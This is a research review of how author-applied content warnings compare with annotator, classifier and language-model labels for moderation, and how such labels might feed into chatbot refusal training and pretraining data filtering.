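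*Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) presents X-Sensitive, a dataset of 8,000 posts from X. The team searched for posts by keyword and asked outside annotators to sort them into categories based on platform guidelines. The final categories are conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit content, drugs, self-harm and spam. The team had wanted to separate hate speech from other attacks, but merged the two because the annotators disagreed too often.

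About half of the posts fitted none of the six categories. The words most typical of those posts were "physically", "depressing", "triggering", "mental" and "depression". On AO3, a "Depression" tag counts as a warning under a general mental health label, one of the most common labels in the dataset. If users on X had added a depression warning to such posts, it would have counted as an error under the annotators' definition of self-harm, which covers posts that depict, promote or glorify harming oneself.

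Wiegmann and colleagues described warnings as "orthogonal" to taxonomies of violence, hate speech or toxicity, because a story can evoke disturbing images without anyone intending harm. They hoped that warning data might reduce human moderators' exposure to extreme content, but said they could not tell whether a model trained on fan fiction would work for moderation. Social media posts are shorter than fan fiction, with less description and more direct speech.

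### Categories that authors rarely mark

The cells in the first column are empty where writers are unlikely to add a warning. A scam works only if the reader doesn't recognise it, so a fraudster has good reason not to add one. People who spread false election dates may believe them. Instructions for making a weapon may read like any other technical document, and many readers would find them dull rather than upsetting.

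Authors do put warnings on stories about bullying and stalking, but harassers seldom label their own messages, because they want the target to read them. Bluesky also doesn't let them apply a harassment label. Authors can apply only the labels built into AT Protocol, and its documentation mentions harassment and misinformation only as labels that a separate moderation service might define.

For these categories, a dataset of author labels would have almost no positive examples. It would also make the classifier somewhat worse if researchers treated unmarked posts as harmless, because the classifier would then be trained on every phishing message as an example of a harmless post. Reweighting can't fix this, because if the probability that an author marks such a post is zero, there are no marked posts to give extra weight to.

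### Warnings and toxicity scores on Pleroma

Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, compared author warnings with toxicity scores on the same network. They studied Pleroma, software for independently run servers that can exchange posts with Mastodon. The 30 largest Pleroma servers in their collection held 9.9 million posts by about 117,000 users, dating from January 2017 to January 2021. Many of these posts came from other servers.

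The Perspective API scored each post from 0 to 1, and the team called a post toxic if it scored above 0.5. By this measure, 12.15% of posts were toxic, while authors had marked 5.4% with a warning.

For each server, the team trained one classifier to predict the warnings and another to predict the Perspective labels. Both used logistic regression on word counts, a simple method that suits volunteers' cheap hardware. The team trained each classifier on 80% of the server's posts and tested it on the rest, using the same kind of label for both.

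| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Author warnings | 0.6 or less on most servers, above 0.7 on only two |
| Perspective labels | Above 0.8 on every server, 0.84 on average |

Perspective labels averaged 40% higher than warnings, which puts the average for warnings at about 0.60. Cohen's kappa between the two was 0.01.

That kappa is close to zero, but the two sets of labels still agree on most posts. If both rates describe the same posts and the labels were unrelated, they would agree by chance on this share:

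0.054 × 0.1215 + 0.946 × 0.8785 = 0.838

A kappa of 0.01 raises this to 0.838 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.838) = 0.839, or about 84%. The same figures give the approximate make-up of 1,000 posts:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 | 47 |
| No warning | 114 | 832 |

Nearly all of the agreement comes from the 832 posts with neither a warning nor a toxic label. A program that called every post harmless would agree with Perspective on 88% of posts, more often than the authors did. Perspective labels about 14% of the posts with a warning as toxic, compared with 12% of all posts, so a warning barely helps predict Perspective's label.

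The difference in rates explains only part of the low kappa. If all 54 posts with a warning had been toxic, kappa would have been 0.58.

### Tests with altered labels

The Perspective labels apply one definition to every server, while real administrators would make mistakes and follow different policies. Bin Zia and colleagues simulated mistakes by reversing the labels on 5% to 25% of each server's training posts, chosen at random. With 25% reversed, average macro-F1 fell by only 11.9%.

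They simulated differences in policy by picking the most popular topic on each server, apart from general conversation, and relabelling every training post on that topic as non-toxic. The topic was sexual material on a server for adult content, for example, and human rights on one with many discussions of gender. Macro-F1 fell by 4.7%. The team says the drop was smaller because the new labels were consistent, and a model can learn an exception that always applies.

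In the random test, reversing a quarter of the Perspective labels produces a set that matches the original on 75% of posts, fewer than the 84% on which warnings and Perspective agree. But kappa between the old and new labels is about 0.30, because the reversed set still contains most of the original information. The warnings match Perspective on more posts yet contain far less information about toxicity, so it would be a mistake to treat them as Perspective labels with some errors added.

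### Are warnings unsuitable for training?

Bin Zia and colleagues concluded that warnings are unsuitable for training a server's own moderation model. They attributed this to users' different ideas of what is sensitive, and noted that some people put warnings on links to war news.

The conclusion is right for a server that wants to detect toxicity as Perspective defines it, because a model can't learn to find toxic posts from marks that are nearly unrelated to toxicity. But the experiment doesn't support the same conclusion about warnings in general.

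The Perspective labels are another model's output. Perspective scores a post from its words, so a classifier that reads the same words has a good chance of imitating it. An author's warning may depend on an attached picture, a linked article or who is likely to read the post, and none of these appear in the word counts. The score of 0.84 shows that the Perspective labels are easy to predict, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because a simple, wrong rule would also produce predictable labels.

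The low kappa doesn't show which set of labels is wrong. Perspective's toxicity score is meant to detect rude or disrespectful comments "likely to make people leave a discussion", but authors weren't told to apply that criterion. A sober post about a massacre can correctly have both a warning and a low toxicity score.

The team's breakdown of posts by topic suggests that the two definitions differ widely. Among posts written on the 30 servers themselves, Perspective classified 46.3% as toxic in the topic of human rights and gender, 31.4% in politics, and 12.1% in greetings and compliments. It classified only 3.3% as toxic in the topic of "not safe for work" content, where typical words were "nsfw", "porn" and the image extension "jpg". Many authors would put a warning on a pornographic picture, but Perspective analyzes only the accompanying text.

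The paper doesn't report how often authors marked posts in each topic, so this explanation for the low kappa is likely but unproven. To judge the quality of the warnings, someone would have to define what a warning is for and check a sample of posts against that definition. The poor macro-F1 still shows that word counts could not predict the warnings well, whatever authors were marking.

Free labels would have been valuable if they had worked, because few volunteers will label 10,000 posts by hand. Models trained on that many Perspective labels per server averaged 0.75. The team's ModPair system, which lets a server borrow models from servers with similar topics, raised the average for toxicity to 0.89.

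### Predicting warnings as a separate task

In their 2025 study of Mastodon, Bin Zia and colleagues stopped using warnings as a substitute for toxicity labels and instead set out to predict how users marked their own posts.

Each server trained a small language model on 128 posts, in eight rounds. In a system called FedMod, the server also exchanged what it had learned with two others after each round:

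1. The server compared its trending hashtags with those of the other servers and picked the two most similar.
2. It requested the current parameters of their models, but none of their posts.
3. It averaged those parameters with its own and continued training from the result.

The team also tried choosing the two partners at random. The table gives the average macro-F1 per server. The middle column's figures for harmful posts and warnings come from the percentage gains in the paper.

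| Task | Training alone | Random partners | Similar partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts (Perspective labels) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Author warnings | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Most of the improvement for harmful posts came from sharing with any server, similar or not, while more than half of the improvement for warnings came from sharing with similar servers. This would make sense if communities with common interests have similar customs about warnings, but the evidence is weak because the differences are only a few hundredths and the bot task shows the same pattern.

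The team attributed the low scores for warnings to authors using them inconsistently. To support this, they reversed a quarter of the labels for harmful posts during training. The score for training alone fell from 0.63 to 0.55, close to the 0.53 for warnings. That much inconsistency could therefore produce a score about as low as the one for warnings, but so could the small number of marked posts.

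Sharing can backfire when servers' norms conflict. In another test, the team reversed the labels on a quarter of the servers, so that harmful posts were marked harmless and harmless posts harmful. Scores on the other servers fell by about 8% but stayed higher than when those servers trained alone. When half of the servers were reversed, sharing produced worse results than training alone. The team did not repeat this test for warnings. Real communities differ less drastically, but a server that puts warnings on food might still gain little from sharing with one that never does.

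Even the best result for warnings is too low for practical use. At the average rate of marking, a macro-F1 of 0.58 corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.2 on the posts that authors had marked, because macro-F1 also averages in the high score on unmarked posts, which are easy to classify. A larger current model would interpret the posts better and could also process the images. It would still require information about each community's customs, which 128 posts can hardly show.

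### Classifiers that take the definition as input

A developer can now write the custom down instead. Policy-conditioned classifiers take a written definition along with the text and predict whether the text fits the definition. Llama Guard 4 allows this to some extent, since developers can rewrite its category descriptions in the prompt. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained specifically for this purpose. The model has 9 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer graphics card, and outputs 1 or 0.

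The difficulty in training such a model is that it may ignore the policy and rely on a general idea of what hate speech looks like. The team's solution was to show it the same texts under contradictory policies. They built the data in four steps:

1. They wrote a policy for one area of harm, and had a language model reword it without changing the meaning.
2. An automatic labelling tool based on GPT-4 labelled the same texts under both wordings.
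3. People reviewed the texts that had received different labels and clarified the policy. The team repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.
4. The team wrote stricter and looser versions of the policy, some of which differed only in a detail such as one protected group, and labelled the texts again under each version.

A post that insults immigrants might be labeled 1 under one policy and 0 under another. The model can predict both labels correctly only by reading the policy.

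CoPE was tested on policies and texts kept out of its training. It reached an F1 of 0.91 for hate speech, 0.90 for toxicity, 0.89 for sexual content and 0.88 for self-harm, but only 0.73 for harassment. The team couldn't tell whether harassment was harder to classify or its data was less consistent. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored between 0.30 and 0.88 on the same five areas.

These scores deserve some of the same suspicion as the Perspective results. The correct answers came largely from an automatic tool, and people mainly checked cases where its labels conflicted, so CoPE was partly reproducing another model's labels. CoPE scored 0.84 on ETHOS, an outside dataset of hate speech, the same as GPT-4o. ETHOS is a fairer test, but it covers only one category.

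The number of author labels matters less when a classifier can apply a written rule. For example, the administrator of a Mastodon server where many members have eating disorders could write "mark any post that shows or describes food" and apply the rule at once, without first collecting thousands of marked posts. The rule suits this kind of classifier because two readers would usually agree on whether a text describes food. Chakrabarti and colleagues required their policies to produce that level of agreement, and avoided any that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true. "Mark anything that might upset our members" would fail the requirement, though it is probably closer to how many people decide what to mark.

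Existing marks could help the administrator write the rule. Few people would think to list eye contact as a sensitive subject, but it would show up quickly in a sample of posts with warnings. With a draft, the administrator could run the classifier on old posts and read the ones where it disagrees with the author. Some disagreements will come from forgotten warnings or warnings used to hide punchlines, and others from subjects missing from the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues used disagreements between two wordings in much the same way. Their seven areas of harm did not include courtesy warnings, so nobody knows yet how well the method would work for those warnings.

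Authors also know things about their stories, such as what happens later, that a better definition can't supply. A classifier that receives only a death scene can't apply AO3's exception for characters who come back in a later chapter, however clearly the exception is written.

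## Authors and outside annotators as judges of the same text

Authors know their own stories better than any annotator does, but they may be poor judges of how a scene will affect a stranger. Whether the author or an outsider should label a text therefore depends on what the label is for.

### Three votes on each passage

Wiegmann and colleagues collected three votes on each of the 4,135 fan fiction passages in their 2024 study. The study used eight warnings, four about aggression and four about discrimination.

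| Votes in favour of a warning | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| One | 23% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 9% |

Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of annotators, measures how well the annotators agreed. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The votes were split on 37% of passages, and in a split vote two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so the observed disagreement is 0.37 × 2/3 = 0.247. About 26% of all votes were positive, so two votes picked at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.385. That gives an alpha of 1 − 0.247/0.385 = 0.36. The team reports an average of 0.35 for the eight warnings.

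Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.35, although the annotators had a definition and examples. The team attributed this to the annotators' differing sensitivity and opinions about what deserves a warning. Heineking notes in a summary of the study that the passages with three votes often contained heavy slurs or very graphic language.

The shares in the table don't measure how common such scenes are in fan fiction, because the team searched for passages by keyword and the first annotator for each warning kept annotating until there were enough positive passages.

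### One vote or two

A developer has to turn the three votes into a single label to train an ordinary classifier. If one vote is enough, 46% of the passages (about 1,900) are positive. Requiring two votes leaves about 950, and requiring all three leaves about 370.

Suppose 30% of all possible annotators would want a warning on a certain kind of passage, and three annotators vote on each one. The chance of at least one vote for a warning is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, and the chance of at least two is 0.22. A well-trained model would score these passages 0.66 if its training labels required one vote and 0.22 if they required two. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would flag all of them in the first case and none in the second, although the votes are the same.

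The results of the one-vote rule also depend on how many people vote. With ten annotators, 97% of these passages would get at least one positive vote, so hiring more annotators would make the classifier more sensitive even if nobody changed their mind.

Test scores also depend on the rule. A model that reproduced the two-vote labels perfectly would have a recall of 0.50 when tested on the one-vote labels and a precision of 0.39 when tested on the unanimous ones.

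The number of votes needed for a positive label should depend on how the model's flags are used. A reader who wants to avoid a subject loses little from an unnecessary warning, so one vote may be enough. A site that deletes flagged posts should probably require more. Developers can also train on the share of positive votes and choose a cut-off later.

An author's label records one person's judgment. If authors had judged the passages in the example and warned at the same 30% rate as the annotators, a model trained on their labels would score the passages at 0.3 and flag none, so the authors' warnings would not affect its decisions.

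### Did the authors warn too?

The passage study doesn't measure how often annotators and authors agree. The paper doesn't mention any requirement that passages come from stories with the matching warning, so a passage in the racism set could come from a story whose author didn't tag racism.

Looking up the author's tags would help mostly when annotators find something the author didn't tag. If all three annotators find racism in a story without a racism tag, the author either forgot the tag or has a different standard. If they find nothing racist in five sentences from a story with the tag, that doesn't contradict the tag, because the racism may be on another page.

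A direct test would collect posts short enough for annotators to read in full, some marked by their authors and some not. Researchers would hide the marks and ask annotators to label every post. They would also need to specify the question, since annotators' agreement with the authors could be very different if they were asked "Would you want a warning?" rather than "Does this fit our definition of violence?"

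### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the two kinds of question descriptive and prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, as in a survey, and their disagreement counts as information. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies one view, which the guidelines spell out, so a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap.

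A researcher studying which groups find a remark hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues warn against leaving the choice between the two open, because the resulting data neither capture a range of views properly nor reflect one view consistently.

They tested the difference by having 60 people label the same 200 tweets, in three groups of 20:

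| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Annotators given a short definition agreed no better than those who gave their personal opinion, so telling annotators to apply criteria does little to improve agreement unless the criteria are detailed.

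Guidelines can produce high agreement, but whoever writes them decides whose view counts and may leave out the people most affected. Guidelines also don't remove every bias. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which careful instructions reduced racial bias without eliminating it.

Descriptive annotation is expensive to do well, because getting a fair picture of opinion on one text can take dozens or hundreds of people. One study collected ratings from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts.

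Most author labels resemble descriptive annotation, because each author decides what deserves a warning. But in a descriptive dataset, many people judge the same text, so researchers can see where they differ. Authors label only their own texts, and no one else labels those texts. If one author tags a slap as violence and another doesn't tag a beating, researchers can't tell from the labels whether the two disagree about violence or the second forgot to add the tag.

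AO3's four fixed warnings are closer to the prescriptive kind, because they come with rules that moderators enforce.

Annotators in the 2024 passage study had a written definition, but they also had to imagine being someone who might want a warning. Heineking argues that this guessing adds a source of disagreement, since people without a trauma will differ in what they believe about people with one. Recruiting people with the relevant trauma would be ethically questionable, and they might also disagree, because different things remind them of it. Heineking proposes asking instead whether a passage contains any of the acts on a list.

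*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record only their final label, so nobody can tell later which guideline led to it, and proposes recording the guideline too. Some authors give a similar reason without being asked. For example, a Mastodon warning that reads "descriptions of war violence" shows why the post was marked, which an annotator's label of 1 doesn't.

### An experiment with simulated annotators

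Heineking tested the list approach in the same thesis that compared the vocabulary of tagged chapters. There was no money for a large study with people, so Heineking prompted Flan-T5, an older language model with 11 billion parameters, to answer as ten annotators who varied in gender, race, age, education and politics.

Heineking sampled 10,000 passages each for emotional, physical and sexual abuse from chapters with the matching tag. The model answered three prompts for every profile. Two described a person with experience of abuse, either their own or a relative's, and asked whether the text needed a warning, one asking about abuse in general and the other about the specific type. The third, prescriptive prompt left out the personal history and asked whether the text contained acts or consequences of that type of abuse, with examples.

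The table shows the average Cohen's kappa over the 45 possible pairs of profiles:

| Prompt | Emotional abuse | Physical abuse | Sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning for abuse in general | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Warning for the specific type | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Prescriptive, with examples | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Agreement rose with each step, as it did from the descriptive to the prescriptive group in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But one model gave all the answers, and only the profile varied. The prescriptive prompt also changed several things at once, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from the effect of dropping the imagined history.

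Such profiles may not be good substitutes for people. Heineking cites earlier research in which Flan-T5 predicted which texts human annotators would disagree on, with an average F1 of 0.62. For hate speech, the figures were only 0.41 and 0.44. The thesis leaves it to future work to test whether the guidelines would help people agree.

The individual answers show that a rule can make annotators agree on the wrong label. In one passage, a man presses the narrator down on a bed and does things "without consent". Five of the ten profiles gave answers in favor of an abuse warning, but under the prescriptive prompt, none of them labeled the passage as sexual abuse. The examples in that prompt included rape and inappropriate touching but didn't mention consent.

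A longer list could fix that case. The list for emotional abuse did mention gaslighting, and among passages containing that word, the share with ten positive answers rose from 13% under the general prompt to 79% under the prescriptive one. The word doesn't prove that the behaviour occurs, so some of this agreement could be wrong too.

This experiment is closer than the passage study to relabelling work that authors had marked, because every passage came from a chapter with the matching tag. Depending on the prompt and the type of abuse, all ten profiles answered "no" for 46% to 77% of the passages. This shows how little of a tagged chapter may look like abuse to someone who reads only an excerpt. It doesn't show that half or more of the tags were wrong, because Heineking found the passages using words that included "hurt", "sick" and "lie", and many would have come from quiet parts of the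 story.

### Authors' own emotion labels

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) directly compared authors with outsiders as judges of the emotions in a text. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year and ticked the emotions each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral".

Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list, without seeing the author's choices. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models did the same task. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and treated the author's labels as correct:

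| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Annotators similar to the author, other annotators and language models all did badly at identifying the emotions that authors had ticked. The similar annotators did slightly better than the other annotators. The models were no more precise than the similar annotators, but they found more of the ticked emotions. The majority vote may partly explain this, because it drops any emotion that only one person in three noticed, and the models tended to agree with each other more than people did. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so a current one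 might do better.

Outside annotators matched the author's labels well when the words named the feeling, as when an author wrote "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, which its author had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Reddit comments were hard to judge without the rest of the conversation. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that seemed emotional to everyone else.

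That last group casts doubt on using the authors' labels as the standard. Li and colleagues suspected that some of these labels were careless, but kept them because an outsider can't check what someone felt. Some posts could also be up to a year old when their authors labelled them, so the labels may record how an author felt on rereading a post rather than when they wrote it.

### Labels collected at the moment of writing

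Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, avoided the delay by asking people while they were writing. They used a commercial chatbot that shows product recommendations. When a message seemed relevant, a language model wrote a few short questions about it, and the user answered them in a pop-up. For example, someone asking about coffee as a hair dye might be asked how they felt about the smell.

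The team compared 1,962 answers that 327 users gave about feelings and motives with the guesses of outsiders who read the conversation. Each question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Who guessed | Matched the author | Matched when all three guesses agreed | Kappa between guessers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 33% | 37% | 0.07 |
| Selected volunteers | 42–43% | 63% | 0.12 |
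| Language models | 42–43% | 51% | 0.36 |

The figures for the last two groups, 42.3% and 42.8%, are swapped between the paper's text and its table, but the difference is negligible. The volunteers, whom the paper calls experts, answered only 300 of the questions, and all three agreed on just 46.

The models agreed with each other far more than the volunteers did, but they were no better at guessing the author's answer. Even when all three models chose the same option, they were wrong about half the time. High agreement among outside annotators therefore isn't evidence that they know what the author meant.

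The task makes outsiders look somewhat worse at judging than they are. For the hair dye question, the options were "Frustrated", "A bit annoyed", "Neutral" and "Wanting to avoid it", and a person could easily hold two of these at once. The crowd workers also spent so little time on the survey that the team doubted they had read all the conversations.

To check whether the authors' answers were random, the team gave a language model five of an author's earlier answers and had it predict another. The model was right 43% to 47% of the time with the authors' real answers, and 38% to 44% of the time with outsiders' guesses in their place. This shows that the authors answered somewhat consistently, but not that their answers were true.

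The three lead authors belong to the company that runs the chatbot and offer author labelling as a service to other researchers, so they have an interest in the result. They estimate that author labelling costs 8 cents per answer, compared with 17 cents for crowd workers and 19 cents for volunteers if the volunteers had been paid. This comparison assumes one outside label per item, and the usual two or three would widen the gap.

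Because their method asks a question in a pop-up, researchers can also tell a "no" from a missing answer, which they can't do with content warnings. Users completed 84% of the surveys they saw, but they were paid, and people posting on a social network might close the pop-up.

Ma and colleagues also argue that an author's choice of "none of the above" is informative, whereas an annotator who chooses it may lack information. AO3's opt-out is an exception, since an author may choose it just to avoid a spoiler.

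### Feelings, intentions and effects on readers

Authors know directly whether they felt sad while writing, but they have to guess how a stranger will feel while reading. A warning added for readers' sake relies on that guess, so the emotion studies don't justify concluding that authors should label harm as well.

Both teams recognise this limit. Li and colleagues consider outside annotators appropriate for toxicity and hate speech, where a range of perceptions is useful. Ma and colleagues say that identifying hate speech requires a third party. A speaker's sincere belief that a remark about immigrants is harmless does not affect whether the remark insults immigrants.

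Intentions are a harder case because some definitions of harm depend on them. Whether "I'm going to kill you" is a threat or a joke between friends depends partly on what the poster meant, and outsiders are poor at reading tone. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which annotators trying to detect sarcasm reached an F1 of only 0.616 against what the writers had intended. But someone who made a real threat has a reason to call it a joke, so the author's knowledge is useful here only if the author is honest.

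| Question | Who is better placed to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What did the author feel or mean? | The author | Nobody can check the answer |
| Does the story contain a rape scene anywhere? | The author, or anyone who has read all of it | Authors forget, and annotators usually see excerpts |
| Would readers want a warning? | A varied group of likely readers | Needs many people per text |
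| Does the post break a site's rule on hate speech? | Someone trained to apply the rule | The rule may have gaps |

On the second question, the author has a practical advantage because few research groups can pay people to read whole novels. That advantage is shrinking because current language models can read very long texts, though only the author can say what will happen in a chapter that isn't written yet.

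The kappa of 0.01 between Pleroma users' warnings and Perspective's toxicity scores seems less surprising given that the users were probably considering whether readers would want a warning.

### Language models as outside annotators

A model can now do much of the labelling for questions that suit outside annotators. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Naveed and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with Bluesky's moderation service, using 520 posts that the service had labelled "rude" and 786 random posts without any label. Two of the researchers independently judged every post against Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, which the models also received.

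| Comparison on rudeness | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Bluesky and the two researchers, in pairs | 83–92% |
| A model and any of the three | 84–91% |

The models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Given the share of posts that were rude, agreement of 83% to 92% corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.65 to 0.83, well above the 0.35 for fan fiction warnings.

The sample probably made the task easier. It combined posts that moderators had already singled out with random ones, so it had fewer borderline cases than a moderator would see among reported posts. The paper also doesn't mention blinding the two researchers to which set each post came from. The evidence that people applied Bluesky's labels is indirect. More than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post, a delay that Chou and colleagues thought too long and irregular for an automatic system.

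For intolerance and threats, the models correctly cleared 98% to 100% of the posts that the people considered harmless. They varied much more in how many of Bluesky's labelled posts they caught. GPT-5 caught 98% in both categories, while the older GPT-4o caught 76% of the intolerant posts and 72% of the threats. Some of the catches came from providers' content filters, because the researchers counted a blocked request as a "yes". Microsoft's filter blocked 255 of GPT-5's requests in the threat test.

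Small models did well too. One with about 20 billion parameters, which fits on a single consumer graphics card, caught 97% of the intolerant posts and 94% of the threats. These models were current in 2025, and newer ones are more capable. A research group that can't afford annotators could run one on hundreds of thousands of posts.

The models flagged as rude 4% to 9% of the posts that Bluesky and both researchers considered not rude. The researchers' larger sample contained 4.3 million text posts, of which Bluesky had labelled only 26 as rude. Even at a 4% error rate, the models would wrongly flag about 170,000 posts in a collection of that size, so someone would have to check a sample of the flagged posts before training on them.

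The study also left out replies and any post with a picture, a link or a mention of another user, so an outsider was missing less context on the posts that remained. A reply that sounds vicious on its own may be a running joke between two friends, and neither the model nor a hired annotator could identify it as one unless one of the friends had said so.

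## Using author labels in refusal training

Like the judgments of moderators and annotators, an author's label describes text that already exists, whereas a chatbot has to decide whether to write something new. Whether it should refuse depends on who is asking, what they want the text for and which policy the developer has adopted. A graphic violence warning on a war novel is accurate whoever reads it, but a chatbot may have good reason to help an adult novelist with the next chapter and to give a 13-year-old a tamer version.

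Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains refusals on author-applied labels. The nearest work uses labels from classifiers, language models or the users of an image website, so any conclusions drawn from it about author labels are inferences.

### Three requests

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a chapter about the fall of a besieged city that describes the killing in detail. An author who posted the chapter on AO3 would have to warn for graphic violence or openly decline to warn. Developers normally allow the request because describing a sword fight does not give anyone a new way to kill.

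A user might ask how to get into a neighbour's house without setting off the alarm. A chatbot should normally refuse, but authors rarely put content warnings or sensitivity flags on text of this kind.

A third user writes that their partner beat them last night and asks where they can go. Accounts of abuse often carry content warnings, at least on sites where authors customarily add them. Refusing this request does harm because it turns away someone asking for help.

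A model that refused whatever authors tend to warn about would get all three wrong. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more useful distinction. In one of its experiments, classifiers judged what a fully cooperative answer to each request would provide. An "operational" answer provides something that could act on the world, such as a procedure or a script, while an "inert" one provides a stance or an explanation that exists only as prose. The siege is inert and the burglary advice is operational. A heist story could be either, depending on whether the user wants suspense or working instructions, and its author might choose the same warnings in both cases.

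The obvious chatbot equivalent of a content warning is a sentence of warning followed by the answer. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) tells the model that grades its chatbots' replies to count a reply as answered if it gives a disclaimer and then an answer. By that standard, a chatbot that added warnings the way a careful fan fiction author does would be complying with the request.

### What the developers' policies allow

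OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version has three classes of disallowed or limited content:

| Class | What it covers | May the chatbot transform text that the user supplies? |
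|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | No |
| Restricted | Hazardous information, sensitive personal data | Yes |
| Sensitive, allowed in appropriate contexts | Includes erotica and gore | Yes |

AO3's four fixed warnings would not all lead to the same response under these rules. "Underage Sex" roughly matches the prohibited class, so it is the only warning that comes close to a refusal label. "Graphic Depictions of Violence" falls mostly in the sensitive class, where the right response depends on context. "Major Character Death" matches no class, since a chatbot has no reason to refuse to kill off a character. No warning matches the restricted class.

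ChatGPT has been stricter about erotica than these rules are. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that ChatGPT still limited erotic requests and that OpenAI had repeatedly delayed a planned "adult mode" and had no launch date.

The answer also depends on the user's age and intent. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Since August 2026, it has automatically moved users to a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. On intent, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant in the October 2025 Model Spec to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and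 to ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

Rules can also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

A developer who labeled every explicit story "refuse" would have to relabel the collection whenever the policy changed. It would be better to store the author's label as a description and use a separate policy to decide how to respond to it.

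### Where the labels could enter training

A developer could use author labels at four points in building a chatbot:

| Route | Input | Output | Source of the labels in the nearest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A collection of texts with labels | A smaller collection | Language models, classifiers, image-site users |
| Control tokens | The whole collection, with the labels written into it | A model that a developer can steer | Language models, classifiers, image-site users |
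| Screening | Labelled works | A separate classifier that blocks prompts or answers | Authors, but only for predicting warnings |
| Request-and-response pairs | Labelled works, rewritten as conversations | A model that answers or declines | Language models |

### Filtering the pretraining data

The simplest option is to delete all works with warnings before pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

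*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on models with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model and a smaller classifier each gave every web page a risk score from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score. The team then trained each model on ordinary maths problems, because such training is known to weaken safety behaviour, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on all pages and 43.8% for the model trained only on pages that scored 0. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

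A five-point difference between small models is weak evidence on its own, but a follow-up by an overlapping team supports the same conclusion. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested models immediately after pretraining, using ordinary text generation, and found that those trained only on safe pages were the least safe of the models compared.

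Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, removed documents that a classifier rated as toxic, and the resulting model wrote much less toxic text unprompted. But writing less toxic text unprompted is a different skill from declining a harmful request.

Removing dangerous technical knowledge seems to work better. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which removing this knowledge made models more resistant to later retraining by an attacker. A filter based on author warnings would delete war novels and survivors' accounts but keep most instructions for making weapons. The model would probably get worse at writing battle scenes without losing any knowledge of explosives.

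Filtering by user-set labels makes more sense when the developer only wants to control what is in the data. *AnimeAdapter* (2026), a tool for drawing consistent anime characters, started with about 9.1 million records from Danbooru, a website whose users collect and tag anime-style pictures. It dropped pictures rated questionable or explicit, along with those without exactly one subject, and kept about 4.5 million. Because the ratings describe the pictures themselves, the developers could use them to filter the data without guessing how anyone should answer a request.

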